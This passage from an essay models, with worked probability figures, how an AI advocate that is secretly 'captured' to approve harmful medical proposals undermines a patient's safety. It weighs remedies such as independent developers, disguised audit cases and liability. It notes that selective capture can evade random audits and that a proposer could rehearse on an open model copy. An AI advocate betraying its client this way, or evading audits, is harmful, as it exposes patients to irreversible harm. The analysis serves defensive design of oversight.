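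The possibility of capture makes an advocate's approval less reassuring, and a small calculation shows by how much. All its inputs are invented. Suppose 5% of proposals are harmful, and an honest advocate approves 10% of the harmful ones and 90% of the sound ones. If *h* is the share of proposals that are harmful, *a* the chance that a harmful one wins approval and *b* the chance that a sound one does, then Bayes' theorem gives:

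chance of harm after approval = *ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*)

If the advocate is honest, her approval cuts Ana's risk from one in 20 to about one in 170. The calculation is 0.05 × 0.10 divided by (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90), or about 0.6%.

Suppose the advocate has a 10% chance of being captured, and approves everything if it is. A harmful proposal gets through either because of capture or because an honest advocate misses the problem, so *a* = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. Similarly, *b* = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.91. The chance of harm after approval nearly doubles, to about 1.1%.

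Ana could require two advocates to approve. If capture and honest mistakes are both independent between them, the chances multiply, so *a* = 0.19² = 0.0361 and *b* = 0.91² = 0.8281, and the risk falls to about 0.23%. But suppose the same company owns both advocates, so that they are captured together or not at all. Then *a* = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10² = 0.109 and *b* = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90² = 0.829, and the risk is about 0.69%. For 20,000 proposals, 1,000 of them harmful, the results are:

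| Who must approve | Harmful proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Chance of harm after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest advocate | 100 | 17,100 | 0.58% |
| One advocate, 10% chance of capture | 190 | 17,290 | 1.09% |
| Two advocates, independent capture | 36 | 15,734 | 0.23% |
| Two advocates, captured together or not at all | 109 | 15,751 | 0.69% |

The second advocate makes Ana safer in both cases, but three times safer if nobody can capture both at once. However, the pair rejects about 17% of sound treatments, while the single advocate rejects 9%. A third advocate with the same owner would not make Ana any safer. The risk would be about 0.70%, because capturing all three would still let every harmful proposal through, and three honest advocates would reject more good ones.

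These figures assume that capture is equally likely whether the proposal is sound or harmful. A proposer with a sound treatment has less reason to corrupt the advocate, so capture may happen only when the proposal is harmful. If capture happens in 10% of harmful proposals, the results hardly change. The risk is 1.10% with one advocate and 0.23% or 0.70% with two.

Capture now looks rarer, because it affects 10% of the harmful 5% of cases, or one case in 200. An auditor who examined 100 cases at random would have about a 61% chance of seeing no capture, and might then report that the advocate had not been captured.

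Worse, a low overall capture rate can now hide a serious risk. Suppose capture occurs in 5% of all cases. If those cases are random, the chance of harm after approval is about 0.8%. If they include every harmful proposal and no others, the chance is about 5.5%, slightly higher than before anyone consulted the advocate. Ana would then be better off tossing a coin, because the advocate still rejects some sound treatments but never a harmful one. In this model, approval no longer lowers the chance of harm once capture reaches about 89% of harmful proposals.

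An advocate's ability to recognize harmful treatments matters as well as its loyalty. If the proposer is so clever that even an honest advocate approves half of the harmful treatments, the risk of harm after approval is 2.8% with no capture, and a 10% chance of capture raises it only to 3.1%.

### Which remedies are worth having

Having only the client pay the advocate removes the most obvious motive for capture. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026), OpenAI shows ads only on its free and cheapest plans and promises to keep the others ad-free. But a subscription doesn't stop a company from taking money from other sources, and OpenAI has added dots to its paid Plus accounts without ruling out ads in dots. Ana's contract would have to forbid other income connected with her decision. For patients who can't pay, a public fund that pays the same fee whatever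 they decide works almost as well, although a government might have its own reasons to want people to accept.

Using separate developers lowers the risk in the table the most, from 0.69% to 0.23% at best. The real benefit would be smaller, since models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. It would be smaller still if one investor owned both companies or both licensed the same underlying model, so the hospital should check who owns each company and where its model came from.

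Outside audits are necessary but easy to do badly. Random sampling would mostly miss capture aimed at harmful proposals, so auditors should submit harmful proposals of their own, disguised as real ones. Auditors also need access to the model's internals, as the exercise at Anthropic showed. They need protection from capture themselves, because lenient auditors will get more work if the advocate's owner chooses and pays them.

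Open models make it harder for an owner to change an advocate secretly. Ana's hospital could run a fixed copy and let any laboratory examine it. But a proposer could also practise on its own copy, and this drawback now looks more serious because practice is how it would learn to capture the advocate only when it needed to. A sensible compromise is to pair an open advocate with a closed one from another developer, whose tests the proposer can't rehearse.

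Confidentiality limits what a proposer can use against Ana. A proposer who learned from her conversations that she feared dying at 58, as her friend did, could shape the offer around that fear. Her own software might also leak what she tells it. In November 2026, two Californians filed a proposed class action accusing Perplexity of collecting the full addresses of pages that users of its Comet browser visited after turning off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on these allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. Strict confidentiality makes audits harder, because auditors would need to read some conversations. Patients could volunteer theirs, and a secure system could let auditors read the records without taking copies.

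Liability gives the company a reason to prevent capture that it might otherwise ignore. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning could weaken that reason, because it protected Perplexity by treating the assistant's actions on Amazon as the user's own. If a court applied the same idea to consent, a captured advocate's approval might count as Ana's, leaving her nobody to sue. The judges expressly left tort claims open, so this needn't happen. A statute could make the company that controls the advocate responsible for its loyalty. It could also, as with the banks in *Etridge*, stop the proposer from relying on an approval that it should have known came from a captured advocate. But damages would come after the treatment, which is permanent.

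The right to change advocate is easy to provide and protects Ana against an owner whose misconduct becomes public, such as one that starts taking commissions. It does little about hidden capture, because she would have no reason to leave. It is also of little use if she would lose ten years of knowledge about her life by changing, so she should be able to take those records with her. She should give the new advocate her own yearly statements first and let it form its view of her before it reads the old advocate's notes, which might carry the old owner's influence.
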